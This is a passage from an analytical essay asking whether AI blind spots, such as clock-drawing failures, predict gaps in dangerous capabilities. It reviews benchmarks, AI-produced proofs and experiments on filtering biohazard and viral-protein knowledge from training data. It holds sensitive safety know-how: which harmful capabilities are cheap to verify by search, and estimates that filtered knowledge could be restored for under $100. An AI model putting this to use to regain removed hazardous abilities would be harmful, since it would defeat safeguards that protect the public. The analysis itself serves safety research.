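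Marcus then tried new prompts. One described a stage with five figures in a fixed order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child holding up a donkey, and a doctor with a bicycle without wheels. In four attempts, GPT-4o never got the whole scene right. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Alexander answered that GPT-4o also succeeded on unpublished prompts of about the same difficulty, including one that Marcus had supplied. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene with a scientist holding a blue frisbee and a red basketball resting on it. The stage scene is a poor test of contamination because it is much harder than the prompts in the bet. It has at least ten details to get right. A generator with an independent 90 percent chance on each of ten details would get the whole picture right 35 percent of the time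 and fail four times in a row 18 percent of the time, whether or not it had trained on the bet's prompts.

A failure can also remain unfixed after it becomes well known. Marcus made "a horse riding an astronaut" a well-known failure in 2022. He reports in *Image generation* that he tried it on Google's Imagen 4 in June 2025 and got four wrong pictures out of four.

Yet Marcus is right that five successes don't establish a general skill. When Alexander himself combined elements of the bet into one long prompt about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, GPT-4o could not get it quite right.

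Marcus and Alexander also disagreed less than their titles suggest. In 2022 Marcus had offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he agreed that they would. He claimed that the next update would fix particular problems with DALL-E. Marcus had written in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the question was about "the replicability of the general phenomena", whether or not the specific prompts still failed.

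Both expectations have held up so far. Davis's prompts for a ladder and a bicycle with labelled parts failed in 2024 and worked in 2025, but Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (August 2026) reported that AI systems were still putting wrong labels on pictures. A forecaster can't rely on a particular blind spot to last. Expecting people to keep finding blind spots of the same general kind is safer, but it is a much weaker basis for a forecast because it could hold even if the models improved a lot.

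Marcus's 2022 essay also includes a warning from Davis about retesting only the prompts that a model failed. In *My Bet*, Alexander had given a newer version of GPT-3 nine text prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right. Davis objected that this kind of retest can't detect backsliding. Some failures will also disappear by chance. If a generator draws something correctly half the time, it will get half of its failures right on the next try even if it hasn't improved. Davis's own reruns can detect backsliding because they include the prompts that had already worked.

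### Gwern's forecast

Gwern, who later judged the bet, had made a prediction of the same kind in 2022. Gwern, in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, went through DALL-E 2's known failures and gave a cause for each:

| Failure | Gwern's explanation in 2022 | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anime and realistic faces | OpenAI's own choice | A change of policy |
| Garbled text in pictures | The model's input hid how words are spelled; perhaps too few pictures with text | More or synthetic examples, a better design, larger models |
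| Objects arranged wrongly | A small text encoder squeezed the whole prompt into one fixed-size summary | A proper language model as the text encoder |

Gwern concluded that known techniques could solve all of these problems, and the forecast has held up well. Generating anime was routine by late 2023. According to Gwern's update, generators such as Google's Nano Banana Pro could produce large amounts of accurate text by mid-2026. GPT-4o's success on the bet and on Davis's prompts fits the prediction about arranging objects.

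The forecast is weaker as evidence for scaling alone. Despite its title, it relied on better text encoders and designs as well as larger models, and companies changed all of these together. It also gave no dates, and Gwern allowed that garbled text might have "an obvious fix but won't be implemented for a long time". A reader could have accepted every diagnosis without knowing whether the fixes would take six months or four years.

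### Benchmark drift

A benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a standard way of grading the results, should provide a better record than a few famous examples, but it can go out of date. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined GenEval, a popular set of 553 simple prompts from 2023. An object detector and CLIP grade the pictures. When GenEval came out, the automatic grades matched people's judgments on 83 percent of pictures.

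Kamath and colleagues collected about 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, scored 44.8 percent on the automatic test and 42.5 percent with human judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, scored 75.4 percent on the automatic test and 93.1 percent with human judges. The researchers call this growing disagreement benchmark drift. In one case, the detector used for the automatic test failed to recognise a dining table drawn by a newer generator. It had been trained on older photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them.

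This drift makes a failure appear to last longer than it does. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image generators, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures that GenEval's grader had rejected, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. If a generator is reported to still fail a quarter of simple prompts, that figure may reflect the grader's weaknesses.

The failures return when the prompts are harder. Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 new prompts, each with three to ten elements, such as objects, colours, numbers and relations. According to human judges, Qwen-Image, the best of the eight generators, got 85.3 percent of the elements right but only 35.8 percent of whole prompts. That is close to the multiplicative rule's prediction of about 38 percent, which assumes that each element independently has an 85.3 percent chance of being right.

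Unlike an outdated grader, contamination can make models look better than they are. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) warns that developers may tune their models to any fixed set of prompts, so it continually generates new ones. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image model, calls for benchmarks that keep their test prompts secret and check for leaks.

Another way round the problem is to write new prompts and give them to old and new models at the same time. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, did this with 801 very difficult prompts, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass needle pointing towards the setting sun. The share of prompts that OpenAI's models got completely right rose with each release:

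| Model | Completely right, all prompts | Completely right, prompts that contradict common sense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 23.0% |

The prompts were new, so training on them can't explain the rise. The rise is therefore the best evidence that OpenAI's generators have improved in general and have not just learned the famous examples. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the grader skipped pictures it could not analyse and each model's score covers a slightly different set. Not every company's models improved. FLUX.1 dev and its successor, FLUX.2 dev, both scored 3.5 percent.

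Many of the remaining failures may not last long. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew them, the score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 percent. On prompts that require a calculation, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8 percent. The generator could evidently draw many of these scenes once another model had worked out what they should contain. On prompts about space and perspective, however, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 percent.

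### Why some failures last

Companies have more reason to fix a failure once it is famous, which may have helped with the wine glass. Fame is clearly not enough, given the horse riding an astronaut and the clocks that most current generators still get wrong. Famous failures are also a poor sample for estimating how long blind spots last, because companies know about them.

Commercial value seems to matter more. Gwern noted in 2022 that nobody would pay for pictures full of garbled text, and accurate text is now one of the clearest successes. By contrast, few customers need a picture of a violin without a bridge. Marcus and Davis suspected that ChatGPT had improved faster at mathematical word problems than at pictures because OpenAI had put more work into the word problems.

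It also helps if examples are easy to make. A program can place random words on random pictures, as Gwern suggested, to produce unlimited training data for text. But clocks are just as easy to generate by computer, as Güzelant and colleagues showed. Many companies still sell generators that can't draw a clock showing 6:50, which suggests that they haven't tried very hard or that the way they feed the time into the model interferes.

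A design change can fix many failures at once, including ones nobody was trying to fix. This probably happened with Davis's prompts in 2025. Such changes are the hardest for outsiders to forecast because the old failures give little warning of them.

These causes have different implications for dangerous capabilities. A developer who filters hazardous material out of the training data will not collect examples of it to please customers, so fixing an ordinary blind spot through targeted training is little evidence of how long the gap left by filtering will last. Better designs and more general skill could narrow both gaps without anyone intending it.

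## Language models that fail easy tasks and solve open problems

Most of the dangerous capabilities that worry forecasters, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon, would come from language models rather than image generators. Image generators' failures with clocks and wine glasses matter to these forecasts only if the transfer premise holds, meaning that what is true of blind spots is also true of dangerous capabilities. Language models allow a fairer test of that premise because researchers can give the same model both an easy exam and a research problem.

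### Improbable answers

A language model learns by predicting which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) predicted that this training would make a model more accurate when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

One of these tasks is decoding rot-13, a simple cipher in which each letter is replaced by the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png". To decode a message, one moves every letter back 13 places, whether or not the result makes sense. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an improbable one.

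As with clocks, the model produces something common in place of the less common thing the task requires. But McCoy and colleagues wrote that, for a system trained to predict the next word, "it becomes remarkable that they can perform rot-13 or acronym formation at all". They did not conclude that language models can only repeat their data.

### Humanity's First Exam

GPT-4 is now old, and the best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

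Kelly and colleagues started from embarrassing failures that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required at least three out of four people to solve the original question without tools, and individual people got 90.8 percent of the final originals right. Each original has three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill.

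Eighteen models then answered every question six times. The table shows results for six of those models. The last column gives the strictest measure, which is the chance that a model answers a question and all three of its variants correctly four times each.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
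| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent on the strictest measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did hardly better with four tries than with one, so about 2 percent of the questions must be near blind spots that it gets wrong nearly every time.

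These failures are very narrow, though. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a group of four related questions, it usually did so on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three versions combined in 11 of 324. Kelly and colleagues concluded that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability. A model's failure on one question is a poor guide to whether it would fail another that differs only in its details, so it is unlikely to be a good guide to whether the model could design a weapon.

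Most of the mistakes also had little to do with improbable answers. About 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Only 8 percent came from falling back on something familiar, such as the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key detail had changed. That is less than 1 percent of all the models' answers, whereas the image generators in Cazzaniga's test often fell back on 10:10 even when the prompt named other times. The comparison is rough because many of the exam's questions have no familiar version to fall back on.

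The exam also casts doubt on the forecasting argument's assumption that a model which fails at something so easy must be far from doing anything hard. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the kinds that people did better on. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects, which was one of the models' weakest areas. Because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models had gotten wrong, the exam overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks, but it does show that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models.

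### Results that no training set contained

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that their formulas differ only in their signs. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that no method using only addition and multiplication can find the permanent quickly, because the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

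Anthropic's proof came from an internal version of its model Claude. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the paper containing the proof is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Eleven days later, OpenAI published six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth space that can be stretched and bent into a four-dimensional sphere without tearing can also be turned into one without creasing. OpenAI's model constructed "exotic" spheres that can't be turned into the ordinary sphere without a crease. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) explains that this is a different question from the three-dimensional one that Grigori Perelman settled in 2002–2003.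 GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem.

No model could have learned these answers from its training data, because nobody had found them, but it could have learned the tools. OpenAI gave two proofs that exotic spheres exist. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, the mathematician Kim Morrison (2026) writes that one of them follows a programme Morrison had helped to develop and uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison and two colleagues had defined in earlier papers. This looks like composition on a large scale, with published tools combined in a way that nobody had managed before.

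The VP ≠ VNP proofs may have gone further. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thought that they went far beyond existing techniques, according to Zhang (2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. There is no accepted way to measure how far a proof goes beyond existing techniques. Nobody can count the attributes in which it differs from the most similar published proof, as one can with a small blue triangle. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

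FrontierMath is a fixed set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Problems in its hardest part, Tier 4, can take experts weeks. The best Tier 4 score was about 5 percent when the tier opened in July 2025. It rose to 13 percent with GPT-5 Pro (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*) and to 38 percent with GPT-5.4 Pro (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 percent. By then the model had solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by any AI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, 2026).

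Neither changes to the problems nor OpenAI's access to some of them comes close to explaining the rise from 5 to 97.6 percent. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original tier. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the ones OpenAI had never seen, so at that point there was no sign that access had helped.

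### How often the models fail at research

Famous proofs, like famous failures, are a selected sample. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." To get a proper success rate, they chose 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied, and gave five AI systems one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the other four solved none. These rates may somewhat understate the systems' mathematical ability, since the systems had to write each proof in Lean and could fail at that step.

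The 3 percent figure was soon out of date. By October 29, about two months after the benchmark appeared, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a mass release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's web page for *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). All the models Epoch AI had tested by then were trained on data from June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the problems.

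In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) worked out a success rate for the October release. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or roughly 9 percent. It described 63 percent of those results as full solutions, which would be about 6 percent of the problems tried.

Models still usually fail on open problems, but this matters less than it would in an exam. However many attempts fail, a mathematician needs only one correct proof of a conjecture, and someone who wants to break into a computer needs only one attack that works. *Humanity's First Exam*, by contrast, penalises a model for a single wrong answer in 16.

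### Search with a check

Suppose a model has a chance of 1 in 1,000 of finding a proof on any one attempt, so that a single attempt nearly always fails. If it makes N independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct proof, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N.

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof, the chance of getting at least one is 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and more than 99 percent after 5,000. Without a program to check the proofs, someone would have to find the few good ones among thousands of bad ones.

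Lean is a program that checks proofs automatically. In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, the model can write a proof, have Lean check it, read the errors and try again until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Companies can also train a model by giving it many problems and rewarding the answers that pass automatic checks. An image generator usually draws a clock only once, and no program checks the hands and makes it redraw the clock if they show 10:10 instead of the requested time.

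Some of the searches use far more computation than others. According to The Next Web, OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of a model at once for some 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. By contrast, Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a result in the October release cost between $100 and $1,000 on average.

Extra searching helped a model solve more problems in a controlled test. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems, 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems by itself for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model that used much more computing, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much.

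More attempts can't help a model whose chance of solving a problem is zero or close to it. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* described 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath. Each new run added fewer solutions than the last, and the total seemed to level off below 50 percent. Epoch AI guessed that even running every available model repeatedly would solve less than 70 percent. Some of the unsolved problems may have been faulty, since the June 2026 correction found errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath. But the later scores on Tier 4 show that better models solved problems that repeated runs of earlier models had not.

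Long written reasoning works partly as a search within a single answer, because a model can try a step, detect a contradiction and go back. Longer reasoning helps much more with some tasks than with others. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strictest measure fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent for mathematics and procedures, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent for vision. If a model miscounts the keys in a picture, it can reason at length and still be using the wrong number.

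This may also be why rewriting the prompts with a language model helped GPT-Image-2.5 with calculations but not with space and perspective in Hu and colleagues' test. The language model could work through a calculation step by step in text, but it could not check whether the finished scene was right.

### Which dangerous capabilities are cheap to check

If models go beyond their training data by searching through attempts and checking which ones work, forecasters should ask, for each dangerous capability, how someone would tell whether an attempt worked and how long that would take.

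A model can often find out within seconds whether an exploit works, meaning code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it. The model can run the exploit against a copy of the program, then change a line and run it again, without anyone outside noticing.

A biological weapon is very different because someone would have to make the material and test it, which takes laboratories, skilled people and often weeks per attempt. By the multiplicative rule, a plan with many steps fails if any step fails, and a failed experiment may not reveal which step went wrong. Computer programs can check some parts of the work, for example by predicting the shape of a protein. A model can search quickly using such a program, but the result is only as reliable as the program's predictions.

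Persuasion and fraud fall somewhere in between. Only people's reactions show whether a message works, but someone who can send messages to thousands of strangers gets those reactions quickly.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show roughly this pattern. The table compares it with the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
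| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Exploits for recently discovered flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The gains in cybersecurity were much larger than those in biology and chemistry. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because it comes from one release and OpenAI may have put more work into cybersecurity. Percentage points on different benchmarks are also not directly comparable. Automatic checks do not make all fields advance together, either. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) reports that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, although a computer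 can check much of the work in both.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on exploiting security flaws from the previous three months because it was concerned that the model might have learned about older ones in training. During the test, the model also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI judged that it had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework.

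GPT-6 Astra also took *Humanity's First Exam* and scored only 83.4 percent on the strictest measure. It therefore makes mistakes on questions that most people find easy, yet it solves nearly all of Tier 4 and discovers unknown flaws in software. A forecaster who had treated those mistakes as a limit on how far it could go beyond its training data would have been badly wrong about both mathematics and cybersecurity. The transfer premise fails for capabilities that a computer can check. It remains untested for capabilities that need slow experiments, where the reason to expect a delay would be the experiments rather than blind spots.

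### Putting scattered facts together

A model might also recover missing knowledge without any search, by combining facts that appear separately in its training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Connecting the Dots*, motivated by a question about data filtering. If a developer removes a dangerous fact from the training data, could a model still infer it from hints left in many documents?

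They fine-tuned language models on documents that each contained one small piece of evidence, and then asked about the underlying fact. They did this with five tasks, including these three:

- **An unnamed city.** The documents gave distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name. The model could say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it.
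- **A coin.** The documents reported single coin flips. The model could say whether the coin was biased.
- **A function.** The documents gave pairs of numbers, such as 2 and 5 or 4 and 7. The model could state the rule, which here would be "add 3", and also apply it backwards.

The models did this without writing out any reasoning and without seeing the documents again when they answered. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated facts. The experiment was also easier than the real problem in one respect, because the fine-tuning documents were full of hints about the same fact, while hints about a dangerous fact in real training data might be a few pages among billions.

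Combining just two facts can be harder than this. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts, so that no model could know the answers already. For example, a model might learn that Anna's spouse is Boris and that Boris was born in Lima, and then be asked where Anna's spouse was born. The researchers worded each fact in 30 ways to help the models learn it. For some sets of facts, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. The test used other sets, for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

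All the models learned the separate facts well. They could answer the questions that combined them if they wrote out their reasoning first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Other tests made the failure look less fundamental. Models could answer at once if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if one was a real fact they had learned in their original training. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) then traced the problem to fine-tuning. In the example, fine-tuning teaches the model to say "Boris" as an answer, but the next step needs Boris as a person the model knows other things about. When the researchers wrote the new facts into the model in that second form, it combined them more often than it combined facts it already knew.

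This resembles many of the failures in image generators. The model had both parts, and an intervention showed that the obstacle was how it had learned them. Here, though, the simplest remedy is for the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which current language models routinely do without any intervention. A developer who removes a dangerous conclusion from the training data but leaves in the facts that support it therefore can't count on a model failing to connect them.

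The two-hop questions did give the models a large hint, since "Anna's spouse" indicates which fact to look up first. Someone trying to fill a real gap in a model's knowledge may not know which facts to combine, so the model would have to find them among everything it has learned.

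## Models trained without hazardous knowledge

Data filtering allows a more direct test than clocks or wine glasses. Researchers remove a topic from the training data, train a model on the rest and see what it can still do. They know what they tried to remove, and they can train a second model on the complete data for comparison. The topic can also be much more relevant to dangerous capabilities than the fill level of a glass is.

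A model trained on filtered data can still learn about the removed topic, either from material the filter missed or by working it out from related material. Only the latter would show that the model can go beyond its training data, and most of the experiments can't fully distinguish the two.

### Facts about biological threats

The best-known experiment concerns biology that could help someone make a weapon. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. One learned from unfiltered text and the others from filtered versions. The filter had two stages:

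1. **Keywords.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8 percent of them.
2. **Classifier.** A smaller model read the flagged documents and estimated whether each one really dealt with hazardous biology.

The strict version of the filter deleted everything the keywords flagged. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but used the classifier in the last phase, when the model learns from 50 billion tokens of selected text. In that phase, it deleted 5 percent of the documents, while the strict version deleted 9 percent. The milder version was the most effective setup, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work.

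To measure what the models still knew, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. A model can score 46 percent on the original questions by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never compares the answers side by side.

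The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the harder version. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. They showed no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

A low score could still be an elicitation failure, as it often was for image generators. Training the models further helps to distinguish this from missing knowledge. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers apply to a finished model to scramble its processing of hazardous text. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores on the biology questions. They can't have learned the answers from those articles, so they must still have had the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change.

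The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, while earlier safeguards typically failed within several hundred steps. In Donoway and colleagues' terms, further training would have had to teach them this knowledge, not just elicit it. No test of a deployed image generator shows a gap in knowledge this clearly.

The gap was mostly in factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so they could evidently still read a technical passage on the removed topic and use what it said. But this was an easy test of that skill, because each abstract contained the answer and the models did not have to find the right paper or combine several.

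The researchers also trained some models on false statements about biological threats. They expected this to lower the scores further, but it often raised the scores of the filtered models. False documents can't teach correct facts, and the researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A small rise in a proxy score is therefore weak evidence that a model has reconstructed what the filter removed.

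### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic found a much weaker effect in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models, one with the flagged documents and one without. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP, the larger question set that includes WMDP-Bio, from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing scores 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

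The two experiments are hard to compare. Anthropic describes its model only as medium-sized, and even the unfiltered version scored less than nine points above guessing, which left little for the filter to remove. The filters also differed. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, while Anthropic chose a threshold that preserved harmless abilities.

Anthropic's results also show how hard it is to identify which documents to remove. The classifier that did best on the researchers' artificial test documents was a large model with written instructions. When they added it to the filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They did not test whether the effect of filtering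 would survive later training.

### Removing medicine word by word

Deleting whole documents can leave fragments of the unwanted material in the documents that remain. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short French passages in a few of them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention this case as a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. In the stronger of their two versions, a placeholder replaces each token that a classifier flags, so the model never trains on the original.

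The models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous capabilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a proxy and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. The largest filtered models scored close to random guessing on two medical exams. Their answers to common health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores fell slightly on biology but not on other subjects.

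Rathi and Radford measured how well each model trained on filtered data predicted medical text, then estimated how much computing a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict it equally well. For the largest model with token filtering, the estimate was about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train that model. With document filtering, it was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

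The 1/7,000 figure is less certain than the trend. Under the training recipe used, computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any in the main experiment, so the figure seems to rest on extending the trend line below the smallest model.

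### Slower learning or none

It is tempting to conclude that larger models don't rebuild what a filter removed. The slowdown can't show this, because it compares two kinds of model that may both be improving. Suppose that a model's error on medical text falls with computing C as aC^(−α) without filtering and as bC^(−β) with it. Setting the two errors equal gives

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α).

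If β is smaller than α, the slowdown grows with C, but the filtered model keeps improving as long as β is greater than zero. For example, if β is half of α, using 100 times as much computing makes the slowdown 10 times larger, but the filtered model then matches an unfiltered model that used 10 times as much computing as the one it matched before.

Rathi and Radford report smaller exponents for the filtered models, which means these models progress more slowly on the removed topic. This supports the claim that larger models fall further behind on that topic, but not that they stop learning about it.

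The source of the remaining progress is also unclear. The best classifier still mislabelled about 11 percent of tokens in tests, so some medical text got through. When the researchers deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Much of the progress may therefore come from medical text that the filter missed, rather than from the model reconstructing what was removed. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in larger models, which might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples that a filter misses.

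Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested a newer method meant to make the gap harder to close. They also removed medical documents from the training data, but at regular intervals during training they used some of those documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their model of about one billion weights needed more than 20 times as much later training on such text as a model with filtering alone.

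That was still only about 2 million tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the model's original training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood training on far more tokens, but the tests differ. Predicting medical text depends partly on its vocabulary and style, which a model can probably pick up quickly, while answering questions about it requires knowing the facts.

### Viral proteins

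Protein language models let researchers test a skill rather than knowledge of facts. The models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by predicting the ones researchers have hidden. They can then help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of several of these models exclude viral sequences from the training data to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

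In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained on data that lacked some or all viral proteins. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

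Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As in the medical experiment, the gap grew with model size. For mutations, the researchers measured the correlation between a model's ranking of the effects and laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows how much this correlation improved between the smallest model and the largest. The filtered models in the table were trained without any proteins labelled as viral.

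| Proteins | Gain without filtering | Gain with filtering | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% (13–60%) |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% (96–103%) |

This result answers the question about scale better than the medical slowdown does, because it shows the filtered models' own progress. They kept about a third of the improvement on viral proteins, although the wide confidence interval allows for much less or more. Some of that third could come from close relatives of viral proteins, which this version of the filter left in the training data. But viral proteins also follow many of the same chemical rules as other proteins, so a model can probably learn part of the skill from permitted data.

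Maiwald and colleagues gave the largest filtered model extra training on mutations in non-viral proteins only. This closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral mutations, and 33 percent on a separate set of viral tests. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

The models generalized less from one family of viruses to another. In models of 650 million weights, removing some families from the training data did little damage to predictions about the others. Most of the damage in the largest model came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best. An average across all viruses would therefore be a poor guide to how filtering affects any particular one.

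Later training can restore abilities that filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that full recovery in their largest model would cost less than $80 in computing, and that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Neither estimate includes the cost of finding suitable data. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, but O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle for hazardous text. They note that the harmless WMDP datasets and questions alone cost more than $200,000 to make.

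### Pictures of children

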